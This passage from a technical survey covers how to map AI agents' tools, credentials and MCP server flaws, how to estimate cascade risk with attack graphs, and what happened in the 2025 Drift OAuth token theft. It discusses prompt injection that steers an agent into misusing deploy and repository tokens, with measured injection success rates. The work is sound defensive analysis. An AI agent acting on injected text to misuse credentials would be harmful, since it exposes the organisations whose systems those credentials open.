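The component graph can also serve as an inventory. Many companies keep a software bill of materials, a list of the packages in a program. According to *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026), the tools that generate these lists rely heavily on the files where developers declare packages. Only one of the tools studied, cdxgen, scanned source code for dependencies, and only with non-default settings. A software bill of materials might therefore include LangGraph but not the agents a developer built with it.

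*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposed an agent bill of materials that would add models, system prompts, initial memory and MCP servers. As of April 2026, it had no agreed standard or prototype. One difficulty is that a company using a closed model can't inspect the model's weights and has to trust the provider's description of them.

AgentFlow generates a list of this kind from code. Wang and colleagues compared it with three other tools on 100 projects:

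| Tool | Components listed | Links between components | Which agent has which tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 2,295 | 1,008 | yes |
| Trusera AI-BOM | 3,615 | 0 | no |
| Drako Agent BOM | 971 | 107 | no |
| Cisco AI BOM | 141 | 22 | no |

These are counts, so they don't show how many entries are correct. The last column matters most for credentials. If a list shows only that the support team's software includes a deployment tool, an auditor can't tell whether the agent that reads customer email can call it.

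Code doesn't fully describe the agent a company deploys, because administrators can set permissions and approvals elsewhere. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) therefore proposes a record of the deployed agent's configuration, including its tools, credentials, approvals, memory and the data it can reach. Before each release, the company could compare this record with the previous version to spot newly added permissions.

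### Guards and trust boundaries

AgentFlow starts with the agents and maps what they can reach. AgentSecGraph, which Cui released in 2026, starts with each sensitive operation in the code and traces backwards. For each operation, it builds a small graph showing where the values it uses may come from, whether they cross from a less trusted context into a more powerful one, and whether anything might restrict them.

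Cui gives the example of three tools that all run a shell command. The first passes the agent's text straight to the command. The second receives the text but overwrites it with a fixed value before the command runs. The third passes the text on but contains a check against a list of allowed commands. A scanner that only searches for shell commands would treat all three alike.

AgentSecGraph found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 repositories. These are candidates for review, not vulnerabilities. It recovered a dependency on some source for 41.15% of them, but the share varied greatly by type:

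| Operation | Candidates | Source dependency found | Possible guard found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing files | 5,013 | 84.14% | 12.61% |
| Reading files | 4,182 | 65.28% | 25.39% |
| Running commands | 2,722 | 34.28% | 11.57% |
| Calling external tools | 5,344 | 11.28% | 1.37% |
| Accessing credentials | 2,548 | 9.85% | 17.82% |
| All types | 23,866 | 41.15% | 12.88% |

The low figure for external tools may miss calls that strangers can influence. AgentSecGraph follows parameters and assignments within a small stretch of code, but the arguments of an external tool call often come from the model through the framework, so there is probably no local chain to follow. This is a serious gap for an agent whose most powerful actions all go through MCP servers.

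Guards greatly affect what an auditor should do with a path. Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 had protections or limits on their use that kept them from qualifying as vulnerabilities. The 22 weren't a random sample, so they don't give a rate for agent software in general. AgentSecGraph records only that a guard may apply, so someone still has to check that it works.

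The evidence on trust boundaries is weaker. The number of boundary crossings equals the number of source dependencies in every category, so Cui doesn't count the crossings as a separate result. AgentSecGraph's accuracy in identifying boundaries remains unmeasured.

### What a missing privilege means for credentials

AgentSecGraph can also record privilege, meaning the permissions with which an operation runs, but it recovered no explicit privilege information from any of the 23,866 candidates. The tool records a privilege only if the privilege appears in the source code in a form it recognises, and it doesn't infer which account a program will run under or what that account is allowed to do.

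Suppose the company runs two copies of the support agent. The deploy token in the first works only for a test version of the product, while the token in the second can replace the live product. AgentSecGraph would produce the same graphs for both because their code is the same, even though a misused token would do far more damage in the second. An auditor would be wrong to read the empty field as "no special permissions".

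The 2,548 credential operations are still a useful place to start because they show where the code appears to handle a secret, and 251 of them had a recovered dependency on a source. But they don't show which systems the secret gives access to. The deploy token may not appear in the agent's code, because the MCP server that holds it can be a separate program in another repository.

The company therefore has to find the remaining facts elsewhere. The MCP server's configuration can show which token the server uses, and the service that issued the token can show what it permits. The company can then add an edge from the deployment tool to the token, and an edge from the token to each system it can change.

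### Crossing a model call

Many programs also call a language model as an ordinary step, for example to turn a customer's question into a database query. A static analyser can't look inside the model, so it needs a rule for whether taint on the question carries over to the query. Standard tools don't treat a model's output as tainted, so they miss real flows, but marking all model output as tainted raises many false alarms.

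In *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026) developed a finer rule. They call each value that a program inserts into a prompt a placeholder and use 24 labels to describe what happens to it. The labels cover how much of the value survives and what form the output takes, such as prose, structured data or code. For example, a translation of a customer's message keeps nearly all of its content, while a satisfaction score from 1 to 5 keeps very little.

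To see how common each outcome is, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 fill in the prompts from 4,154 Python files with plausible values, then ran the prompts and labelled the results. About 15% of the 9,083 placeholders had no visible effect, because the model ignored them, lacked the information or tools to use them, or refused.

The test of the labels used 353 pairs, each with a placeholder and a dangerous operation in the same file. In 110 pairs, reviewers judged that an attacker who controlled the placeholder could reach the operation.

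| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all model output as tainted | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Labels alone | 34.6% | 98.2% | 51.2% |
| A model reads the code, prompt and output | 75.9% | 80.0% | 77.9% |
| Labels, then a model checks the code | 98.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

In the best method, the software discards a pair if all the placeholder's labels mean "no effect". Claude Opus 4.6 then reads the code and decides whether an attacker could use the model's output to reach the dangerous operation. The labels removed 39 false alarms and the code check removed 202. Xu and colleagues didn't test the code check by itself, so it's hard to know how much the labels added.

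I would also be wary of clearing a flow because the model was labeled as having ignored the placeholder. That label describes one run with a harmless value that GPT-5.2 made up, whereas an attacker would choose text the model is unlikely to ignore. Even in this test, seven of the 49 pairs labeled "ignored" were real flows. The labels seem better suited to deciding which alerts to examine first.

### Flaws inside MCP servers

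AgentFlow treats an MCP tool as a single node, but the server behind it is an ordinary program with its own sources and sinks. If the deployment server inserts the version number into a shell command without checking it, a customer's text in that field could change which command runs on the machine that holds the deploy token. Keeping the token out of the agent's context would then no longer protect it.

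Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 53 publicly reported vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. In 43 of the vulnerabilities (81.13%), unchecked input reached a sensitive operation, most often a shell command. About three quarters of the 53 took effect when an agent called a tool, and the rest when the server registered its tools. Fixes changed 204 lines of code on average, and four of the 41 fixes they examined left the server exploitable.

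These flaws are hard to find automatically for much the same reason that agents are hard to map. The analyser has to know which function handles which tool, and servers declare this in many ways. In *Unsafe by Flow*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) examined 200 servers by hand and found the simplest kind of declaration in 54 of 100 Python servers and 30 of 100 JavaScript or TypeScript servers.

MCP-BiFlow first matches each tool's name to the code that handles it, then looks for data flows in two directions. On the request side, it follows the tool's arguments to commands, files, databases and network requests. On the return side, it works backwards from the result the server sends to the agent, looking for outside content that could steer the agent or internal data that shouldn't leave the server.

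MCP-BiFlow detected 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities, compared with 11 for the best alternative and one for CodeQL with its default queries. This is little evidence of how well it detects secrets in tool results, because nearly all of the 32 cases involve a harmful request, and few if any involve only a leak in the response. MCP-BiFlow treats file contents as a source, so it might catch a tool that returns a secrets file, but it has no separate label for credentials and would mark a key the same way as any other text from a file.

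Hou and colleagues then ran it on 15,452 servers. It flagged 549 groups of possible flaws, and after manual review they confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers.

CodeQL's poor score reflects its default rules more than its engine. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) builds the static part of its scanner on CodeQL, with 1,232 lines of custom queries. These treat each tool's parameters as sources and raise an alert only if no suitable sanitiser lies on the path to a dangerous operation. A second set of queries finds the function that contains the alert, so the auditor can tell which tool is affected.

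Sun and colleagues confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 39,884 repositories, 67 of which have received CVE identifiers so far. They report that the full system missed the flaws in ten of 130 vulnerable test servers (7.7%). However, 67 of the 130 were in the test set because the system had already found their flaws. If all ten misses were among the other 63, the miss rate there would be about 16%.

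Until a server is fixed, a company can change the tool descriptions that the model reads. Shi and colleagues added warnings to these descriptions and had the model review each call, which cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 56.61% to 0.04%. They tested only malicious requests, so the results don't show how many legitimate calls the model would refuse. The flaw also remains in the server, and the protection depends on the model judging each call correctly.

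### Possible paths and recorded runs

A graph recovered from an agent's code can include routes that don't appear in a trace of one run. In Wang and colleagues' example, the code allows the research agent to hand over to the operations agent, which may then send an email. If the research agent answered the user directly instead, the trace of that run would contain no handoff and no email, so an auditor who relied on it would have no reason to worry about the route.

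The trace can record a tool that the program attached while running, and it can show whether someone approved the email. Combined with the methods for reconstructing influence, it can also help show which text led to a call. But it usually records an MCP server's reply without the steps inside the server, so a flaw in the server may not appear in the trace.

The company can check the graph recovered from the code and the traces against each other. Let *G* be the set of edges recovered from the code, and *T* the set of edges seen in all the traces so far.

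- An edge in *T* but not in *G* is one that the code analysis missed. If a trace shows the support agent calling a tool that isn't in the graph, someone should add the tool and find out why it was missing.
- An edge in *G* but not in *T* may be impossible in practice, or it may simply not have happened yet. An attacker could be the first to use it, so a lack of recorded use is a poor reason to delete it.

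An edge that appears in neither set stays hidden, and the traces are most likely to miss rare routes to powerful tools. Rerunning the code analysis after each change takes little time, since AgentFlow takes a median of about 14 seconds per project. It won't detect a change in a token's permissions, because those can change without any change to the code.

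## Estimating cascade risk from a dependency graph

A graph recovered from the support agent's code ends at the agent's tools. To estimate how far a compromise would spread, the company has to add the systems the agent's credentials open and whatever those systems can reach. Ganguly and Mukherjee (2022) make a similar point in *IIVA*, where studying a power or water network alone underestimates its risk because failures also arrive from other networks.

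Suppose the support agent can use a repository token, which lets it change the company's code, as well as the deploy token. Suppose too that the company has moved the database key out of the repository, so the deploy token is the only known route to the production database. The graph then has two branches:

```
steered agent → repository token → build system
steered agent → deploy token → production database
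```

The build system is the set of machines that turn code into a release.

### What an arrow means

Published dependency graphs differ in which way their edges point. In *Efficient attack countermeasure selection accounting for recovery and action costs* (Soikkeli, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2019), an edge runs from a component to whatever it depends on, so harm spreads against the direction of the edges. In *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a framework for banks that run agents, an edge runs from a component to whatever depends on it, so harm spreads in the direction of the edges. An analyst who misread the direction would list the systems that could harm the agent instead of those it could harm.

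Failure and compromise can also spread in opposite directions. If the deployment tool breaks, the support agent can't deploy, but if a stranger steers the agent, the harm spreads from the agent to the tool. Narayanan and Nagaraj's graph suits failures. It places an agent that calls another agent as a tool downstream of the agent it calls, so it wouldn't show trouble spreading from the caller to the called agent. The company could add a second edge because the called agent consumes the caller's requests, but the two edges would form a cycle, which the basic framework forbids. To follow a compromise, an edge from A to B should mean that someone who controls A can gain control of B or use it.

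### All inputs or any input

A component with several incoming edges needs a rule for combining them. Soikkeli and colleagues give three rules for availability, where *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the service levels of a component's inputs, from 0 (down) to 1 (full service):

| Type of dependency | Resulting service level |
|---|---|
| Any input is enough | 1 if at least one *aᵢ* = 1, otherwise 0 |
| All inputs are needed | 1 if every *aᵢ* = 1, otherwise 0 |
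| Service degrades | the average of *a*₁ to *a*ₙ |

The same component can be labeled "AND" or "OR", depending on whether the label describes when it works or when it fails. Soikkeli and colleagues use "AND" for a component that needs all its inputs to work. In the fault trees that Ganguly and Mukherjee use, that component is an "OR" because the gates describe failure, and it fails if any input fails.

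Attack graphs apply such rules to what an attacker can do. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* defines two kinds of node, exploits and conditions. An edge from a condition to an exploit means the exploit requires that condition, and an edge from an exploit to a condition means the exploit achieves it. An attacker normally needs all of an exploit's conditions, but any one of the exploits leading to a condition is enough to achieve it.

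A harmful deployment through the support agent might require the attacker to steer the agent, the deploy token to work and an engineer to approve the change. It would let the attacker control code in production, which is a condition for reading the database. The company can stop the attack by preventing any one of these required conditions.

Redundancy, such as a second copy of the production database, can keep a product running when one copy fails, but it can also give a data thief another target. Ganguly and Mukherjee's finding that redundancy makes infrastructure less vulnerable therefore applies to outages and shouldn't be extended to data theft.

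### Reachability

The simplest estimate lists everything an attacker could get to. If *S* is the set of components the attacker already controls, the reachable set is

Reach(*S*) = { *v* : a path leads from some *s* in *S* to *v* }.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, describes a version of this called the blast radius, the set of resources a subject can access in a permission graph. The steered agent's blast radius contains both tokens, the build system and the production database.

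This formula treats every edge as sufficient by itself. If a release also needs an engineer's signing key, following the arrow from the deploy token would wrongly put the database in the set. A more careful method starts with the set of things the attacker controls and keeps adding components whose rules are satisfied by that set, until there are none left to add.

Reachability is useful in the first hours after a compromise, when the company has to decide which credentials to replace and replacing too many is acceptable. It is less useful for planning because it gives likely and very unlikely routes the same weight.

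### Probabilities along the edges

A probabilistic estimate assigns each edge the probability that an attacker at one end reaches the other. In an example with invented numbers, an attacker who has steered the agent reaches the repository token with probability 0.5 and, from there, the build system with probability 0.6. The attacker reaches the deploy token directly from the agent with probability 0.1 and, from there, the production database with probability 0.8.

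| System | Chance, given a steered agent | Loss if reached | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Build system | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 20 | 6 |
| Production database | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 100 | 8 |
| Total | | | 19 |

If each malicious email has a 0.2 chance of steering the agent, the expected loss per email is 0.2 × 19 = 3.8.

Multiplying along a path works because each number is the probability of a step given that the previous one succeeded. The 0.6 is the chance that someone who already has the repository token reaches the build system. An analyst who instead used the overall chance that the build system is compromised would count the first step twice.

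Where several routes lead to one component, the rule for its inputs matters again. If the routes succeed independently with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ),

P(all succeed) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

A Bayesian attack graph combines such rules across a whole network. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2015) uses probabilities because nobody knows what an attacker will do. The method covers networks at rest and networks under attack, where new evidence changes the estimates. Suppose an engineer finds the attacker in the build system, and a steered agent is the only way in. The repository and build-system losses are then certain, so the expected loss rises from 3.8 to 10 + 20 + 8 = 38, assuming the discovery reveals nothing about the deploy token.

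Exact calculation becomes slow on large graphs. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016), by Muñoz-González, Sgandurra, Paudice and Lupu, reports that an approximate method was acceptably accurate on artificial graphs with thousands of nodes.

### What the governance score measures

Additive scores avoid probabilities altogether. Narayanan and Nagaraj first score each agent's own risk:

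*R* = 0.6 × *I* × *A* + 0.4 × *T*.

*I* is the potential harm from 1 to 10, and *A* is the agent's autonomy from 1 to 5. *T* adds a weight for each tool, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for an irreversible action, up to a total of 20. The highest possible score is 38. The framework then adds fixed penalties for trouble upstream:

*R*ᶜ = *R* + 15 × (failed ancestors) + 5 × (blocked ancestors).

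An agent's ancestors are all the agents with a path to it in the dependency graph. An agent counts as failed if it fails a behavioural test. The framework then blocks every agent downstream of it. In a simulation of 17 agents with 15 dependencies, Narayanan and Nagaraj made a trade-execution agent fail, and the framework blocked the six agents downstream. One of these, a report formatter, had one failed and two blocked ancestors, so its score rose from 4.8 to 29.8.

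The penalties count ancestors with problems. They don't measure the chance that a compromise will spread, the damage it would do, or which credentials an agent holds. If we treat the steered agent in the example as the failure, the penalties add 20 to both the build system and the production database. But the attacker reaches the build system almost four times as often as the database, and losing the database does five times as much damage.

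Distance also has the wrong effect if someone reads the score as a likelihood, because each extra blocked ancestor adds 5 points, whereas each extra uncertain step in a chain makes success less likely. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) multiplies trust scores along a chain of skills, so trust can only stay level or fall as the chain gets longer. This reflects the greater number of weak points in a long chain, although a trust score isn't a probability of compromise either.

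Narayanan and Nagaraj present the penalties as calibration choices for reporting severity, not as probabilities. The penalties don't affect the blocking decision, which depends only on whether an agent has a failed or blocked ancestor. The blocked set therefore equals the reachable set by definition. The simulation confirms that the software follows this rule, but it used no live language models and can't show how far real failures would spread.

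The agent's own score is also flawed because a large number of tools can by itself raise an agent's risk tier, which Narayanan and Nagaraj say can't happen. An agent with *I* = 7 and *A* = 3 scores 12.6 without tools, which puts it in the lowest tier. Adding twenty tools that only read internal data raises its score to 16.6, above the 15.2 needed for the middle tier.

### Where the probabilities come from

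Attack tests can supply some of the numbers. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) measured prompt injection in a system of six agents. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, attacks hidden in responses from outside services 44%, and attacks that cascaded through the system 28%. Hagverdiyev's experiment with narrow tokens, which measured how often small models attempted calls outside their tasks, is another starting point.

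These rates are specific to the attack texts, models and tools tested, so a company shouldn't copy them into its own graph without testing. They also apply only when someone tries the attack, so the company would still need to estimate how many attempts it will face each year to calculate an expected annual loss.

Other edges represent facts about configuration. The deploy token either can or can't release code that reads the production database, so the invented 0.8 probably reflects the company's ignorance more than chance. An engineer can replace it with 0 or 1 by checking what the token permits.

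### Shared credentials and cycles

Suppose an attacker has two routes to a system, each with a 0.3 chance of success, and needs only one to work. If the routes are independent, the attacker gets in with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. If both routes use the same credential, the second adds nothing and the probability is 0.3, so assuming independence overstates the risk. The same assumption understates the risk when the attacker needs two keys, each with a 0.3 chance of being stolen. Independent keys give 0.3² = 0.09, but if both are in the same secrets file, the probability is again 0.3. Similarly, a company that requires two approvals for a deployment gains little if one stolen session can supply both.

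The expected loss is 19 whether or not the two branches are independent, because expected losses add, but the chance of a very bad outcome does depend on independence. If the branches are independent, the attacker reaches both the build system and the database in 0.30 × 0.08 = 2.4% of cases. If every attacker who reaches the database also reaches the build system, that figure rises to 8%.

One way to handle this is to give the shared credential its own node. *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2021) moves the uncertainty to the graph's outer nodes, so the inner nodes follow fixed "all" or "any" rules. In a simulation, the software would decide once per trial whether the attacker has the credential, then use that result everywhere the credential works. The share of trials in which the attacker reaches the database is the estimated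 probability of that happening.

Cycles also complicate probability estimates. For example, the repository can trigger the build system, which may be able to write back to the repository. A reachability search ignores components it has already found, but a formula that calculates each component's probability of compromise from the other's has no obvious place to start, and may also count the attacker's return to the repository as a new chance of getting in.

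Narayanan and Nagaraj make a separate copy of a looping agent for each round, up to a fixed limit. *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2016) instead builds a tree from each starting point and records the nodes an attack has passed through. One system can then appear several times, and the method gives it the highest probability among its copies. This can be too low, since for two independent routes with a probability of 0.3 each, it would report 0.3 instead of 0.51.

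### The Drift token theft

Drift is a website chatbot owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Many organisations connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection. In August 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens to copy data from Salesforce accounts. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

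Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* describes the first part of the route, based on an investigation by the security firm Mandiant. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, describe the rest:

1. Between March and June, the attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and used access tokens to look for secrets.
2. The attacker entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took customers' OAuth tokens.
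3. From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. On 9 August, other tokens opened a very small number of Google Workspace email accounts.
4. The attacker searched the exported data for more credentials, including AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake.

In the published description, no one steers the chatbot with text, so taint tracking in the chatbot's context would have had nothing to trace, even though the chatbot's credentials gave access to all these accounts.

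The route still has gaps, as CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account. Salesloft first indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe, but on 28 August Google advised all Drift customers to treat every connected token as potentially compromised.

One customer, the internet company Cloudflare (2025), reported finding 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text of support cases, where its customers had pasted them while asking for help. It replaced them all. The cascade had therefore reached new credentials, but Cloudflare saw no suspicious use of them and no sign that the cascade went further into its systems.

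Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift but had not connected it directly to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. It still replaced its Drift-related secrets. For customers who had connected the two, Salesloft and Salesforce cut the connection on 20 August by revoking the tokens. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) confirms the date.

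The case also shows why a shared credential store matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 700 companies has a 1% chance of losing its token in a year. The expected number of victims is seven a year, whether or not the thefts are independent. But if the tokens are all stolen together from one store, most years have no victims and one year in a hundred has 700.

A further cascade, from Drift to Gainsight, remains unproven. In November 2025, someone used old OAuth tokens from Gainsight, which also had an application connected to Salesforce. Obsidian Security reported that the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have broken into Gainsight with secrets from the Drift theft, then entered about 285 more Salesforce accounts. Details from Prem Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, fit this claim poorly. He says the newest of the 285 tokens dated from August 2023, and the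 full set existed together in Gainsight's systems only around that time, two years before the Drift theft.

Mandiant couldn't determine where the tokens came from, so an analyst shouldn't draw a confirmed edge from Drift to Gainsight. The tokens' age is more instructive, because the oldest dated from 2017 and a credential that never expires keeps its edge in the graph until someone revokes it.

### Why an attacker isn't a random failure

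In some cascade models, failures are accidents. *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) studies robots and similar agents that try to agree on a meeting time despite delays and random noise, which isn't aimed at the weakest robot. Failures spread between the agents according to how strongly their errors are correlated.

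Cloudflare's attacker did look around. The attacker got in on 12 August, listed the kinds of data in the account, and spent hours studying how the support system worked. The attacker returned on 16 August to count the cases, took their text the next day in just over three minutes, and deleted the record of the export job. The search for credentials in the stolen data also shows the attacker using each success to find out where to go next.

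An attacker can also keep trying. In the example, one email reaches the deploy token with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If 50 emails have independent chances, at least one succeeds with probability

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The chance of reaching the database is then about 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.51, compared with 0.016 for a single email. We multiply by 0.8 only once because it represents doubt about what the token permits, and sending more emails won't change those permissions.

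Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent. An agent that resists one version of an attack may resist similar ones, which would lower the total, while an attacker who learns from each reply may raise it. Multiplying the loss per email by the number of emails overstates the total, because fifty times 3.8 is 190 and the most the company can lose in this example is 130.

### Which connection to cut

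The graph is most useful for comparing defences. The table shows the effects of removing one edge and of halving the chance of steering. The last column gives the average value-at-risk, a measure taken from Liu and colleagues. Here it means the average loss in the worst 5% of cases after the attacker has steered the agent, assuming that the two branches are independent.

| Change | Expected loss, given a steered agent | Expected loss per malicious email | Average of the worst 5% |
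|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 3.8 | 118 |
| Cut agent → repository token | 8 | 1.6 | 100 |
| Cut repository token → build system | 13 | 2.6 | 108 |
| Cut agent → deploy token | 11 | 2.2 | 30 |
| Cut deploy token → production database | 11 | 2.2 | 30 |
| Halve the chance of steering | 19 | 1.9 | 118 |

Cutting the agent off from the repository token lowers expected loss the most, even though the database is by far the most valuable system, because the repository branch causes smaller losses much more often. If the company mainly wants to avoid a disaster, cutting the deployment branch is better, since that reduces the average of the worst cases from 118 to 30.

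The two cuts on the deployment branch look equal only because the example assigns no loss to a bad release itself. In practice, keeping the agent away from the deploy token would also prevent the damage from a bad release.

The ranking is also sensitive to the chance of reaching the deploy token, which is the least certain number. The repository branch contributes 11 to the expected loss, and the deployment branch contributes 80 times that chance. If the chance is above 11/80, or about 0.14, instead of the assumed 0.1, cutting the deploy token becomes the better choice by expected loss as well. A company would struggle to measure the difference between 0.10 and 0.14, so it shouldn't choose by expected loss alone.

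The choice of which token to cut also depends on the work each cut would disrupt. Soikkeli and colleagues choose countermeasures by adding losses from interrupted service and recovery to the expected damage from the attack. In their simulations on artificial networks, restoring services while part of an attack continued sometimes gave a lower total than containing all of it. For the support agent, cutting the repository token saves 2.2 per malicious email and cutting the deploy token saves 1.6. If the agent changes code every day but rarely deploys anything, the work lost by cutting the repository token could easily outweigh the extra 0.6 it saves.

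## What missing dependencies do to a risk estimate

The choice of which token to cut depends on a graph that may lack connections an attacker could use. For example, if the build system keeps its own copy of the deploy token to publish releases automatically and nobody recorded this, an attacker who reached the build system could then reach the production database by a route missing from the company's risk estimate. Gaps like this are common in agent software. Some make the estimate too low and others make it too high, so it helps to know what kind of information is missing.

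### Hidden dependencies in agent skills

A skill often relies on other skills, software packages and outside services such as MCP servers, but authors rarely list these in a form that software can read. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,434,046 skills from the SkillsMP marketplace. It found that 36.60% had at least one direct dependency, but only 1.40% had a metadata field that could list dependencies.

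The researchers' tool, SkillDepAnalyzer, recovers the dependencies from the skill's text and scripts:

1. It collects everything in the skill that might be a dependency.
2. It weighs the evidence for each candidate. An installation command is strong evidence. A package name in ordinary text counts only if the package exists in a public registry and the surrounding words suggest that the skill needs it.
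3. It sorts the accepted candidates into skills, packages and services, and keeps doubtful ones as notes outside the graph.
4. It follows each accepted skill and package to its own dependencies, and stops when it meets a skill it has already visited.

Because 58.73% of skills share a name with at least one other, the tool also compares repositories and file paths to find the right skill.

To test SkillDepAnalyzer, two researchers labelled 1,586 dependencies in 500 skills. It had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.98 (F1 0.95). On 100 skills whose dependencies ran three to five levels deep, its precision was 0.98 and its recall 0.93. Five ordinary inventory tools found between 11% and 18% of the dependencies in the 500 skills, mainly because they search only for packages. Even the best of them found only 66% of the packages.

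Jia and colleagues chose the 500 skills to cover all three kinds of dependency, but most skills on the marketplace have none. False alarms may therefore be more common across the whole marketplace than in the test. The tool also doesn't look inside external services, so its graph omits whatever an MCP server relies on.

A reviewer who reads one skill at a time would miss the packages it gets only through other skills. These indirect links make up 71.87% of all pairings between a skill and a package in its graph for npm, the main JavaScript registry, and 73.33% for PyPI, the Python equivalent. For example, 1,495 skills directly require the npm package rimraf, and another 5,160 get it through skills they reuse. In an extreme case, a web-design skill names three other skills and no packages, but its graph contains 1,754 packages. Most skills expand far less, and the median skill has one indirect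 dependency for every two direct ones.

Jia and colleagues also searched the graphs for signs of security problems:

| What the skill's graph contains | Skills | Only through a dependency |
|---|---|---|
| A skill that researchers had reported as malicious | 194 | 26 (13.40%) |
| Text or code that resembles credential theft | 1,189 | 812 (68.29%) |
| A service with access to code repositories or issue trackers | 3,566 | 2,600 (72.91%) |
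| An MCP service with a reported flaw or malicious code | 29 | 27 (93.10%) |
| The npm package axios, which attackers once compromised | 3,413 | 3,345 (98.01%) |

The 93.10% figure comes from only 29 skills, so it's a weak basis for a general rate. The second and third rows rely on pattern matching and don't show that anyone stole a credential. The axios row doesn't show that any skill installed a compromised version, although many skills install whatever version is current.

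The row on code repositories may be the most useful for credentials. One skill in that group never mentions GitHub's MCP server but can lead an agent to it through another skill two steps away. Someone who read and approved the first skill wouldn't know that it could lead the agent to use a GitHub token.

A longer list of dependencies can also exaggerate the danger if an analyst treats every entry as an open route. In the ClawHub study, Li, Guo and colleagues could scan the dependencies of only 3,188 of 48,682 skills, because most declared none. Of the skills whose dependencies they could resolve, 49.6% relied on a package version with a known flaw. But text from the agent could reach the flawed function in only 3.0% of those, so an edge that exists may still deserve a low probability.

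### What software inventories leave out

Ordinary software has better dependency records than skills do, but those records still have large gaps. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) used 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects to test three tools that generate software bills of materials. It compared each result with the project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every package the project installs, including indirect dependencies.

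| Tool | JavaScript packages listed | Rust packages listed |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |

When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty inventories. cdxgen could usually rebuild the inventory for JavaScript by installing the packages itself, but it found only 3.2% of the packages for Rust.

Syft and Trivy often leave out development dependencies, the packages programmers use to build and test a product. In one JavaScript project, Syft listed all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development packages. Leaving them out is defensible in an inventory of the finished product, but not when tracing stolen credentials, because development packages run on programmers' machines and in the build system, where the deploy token may be. Prado and colleagues recommend keeping both kinds of inventory.

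Tools can also record a component but get its connections wrong. In one case, Trivy left out a development package but kept one of its dependencies, which it attached directly to the project. An engineer reading the graph would see that dependency but not the actual path that led to it.

Other evaluations found similar gaps. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026), the tools found fewer than 58.50% of the dependencies in a set of real projects, partly because the projects' own records were incomplete. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review, cites an evaluation in which no tool was complete across different kinds of project.

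These percentages are hard to compare because researchers don't agree on what a complete list is. According to *Poking Around in the Dark*, some treat the package manager's output as complete, some work from the import statements in the code, and others build artificial projects with known contents. Prado and colleagues' lockfiles don't cover packages that a program loads while running, so even a list that scores 100% can still be missing dependencies.

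Even a perfect software inventory wouldn't reveal the build system's copy of the deploy token. An inventory records which software includes which, but not the credentials stored on a machine or the systems those credentials give access to. The company would need to check the build system's configuration, just as it has to look outside the code for the privilege data that AgentSecGraph couldn't recover.

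### A missing route makes the estimate too low

If a compromise can spread along any edge, adding an edge can create a new route but can't close an old one. A graph that lacks a real edge will therefore give an estimate that is too low or, if the edge leads nowhere new, unchanged. Let *E* be the recorded edges and *E*′ the full set. Then

if *E* ⊆ *E*′, Reach_*E*(*S*) ⊆ Reach_*E*′(*S*),

where *S* is again the set of components that the attacker controls at the start.

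In the earlier example, a steered agent led to the production database with probability 0.08, and the expected loss was 19. Suppose an attacker in the build system has a 0.5 chance of getting the deploy token there. If the two routes to the token succeed independently, the calculation becomes:

- token through the build system: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15
- token by either route: 1 − (1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.15) = 0.235
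- production database: 0.235 × 0.8 = 0.188

The database risk more than doubles. The expected loss rises to 5 + 6 + 18.8 = 29.8, and one missing edge accounts for the whole difference.

The edge also changes what the company gains from each defence:

| Change | Expected loss in the recorded graph | Expected loss with the missing edge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 29.8 |
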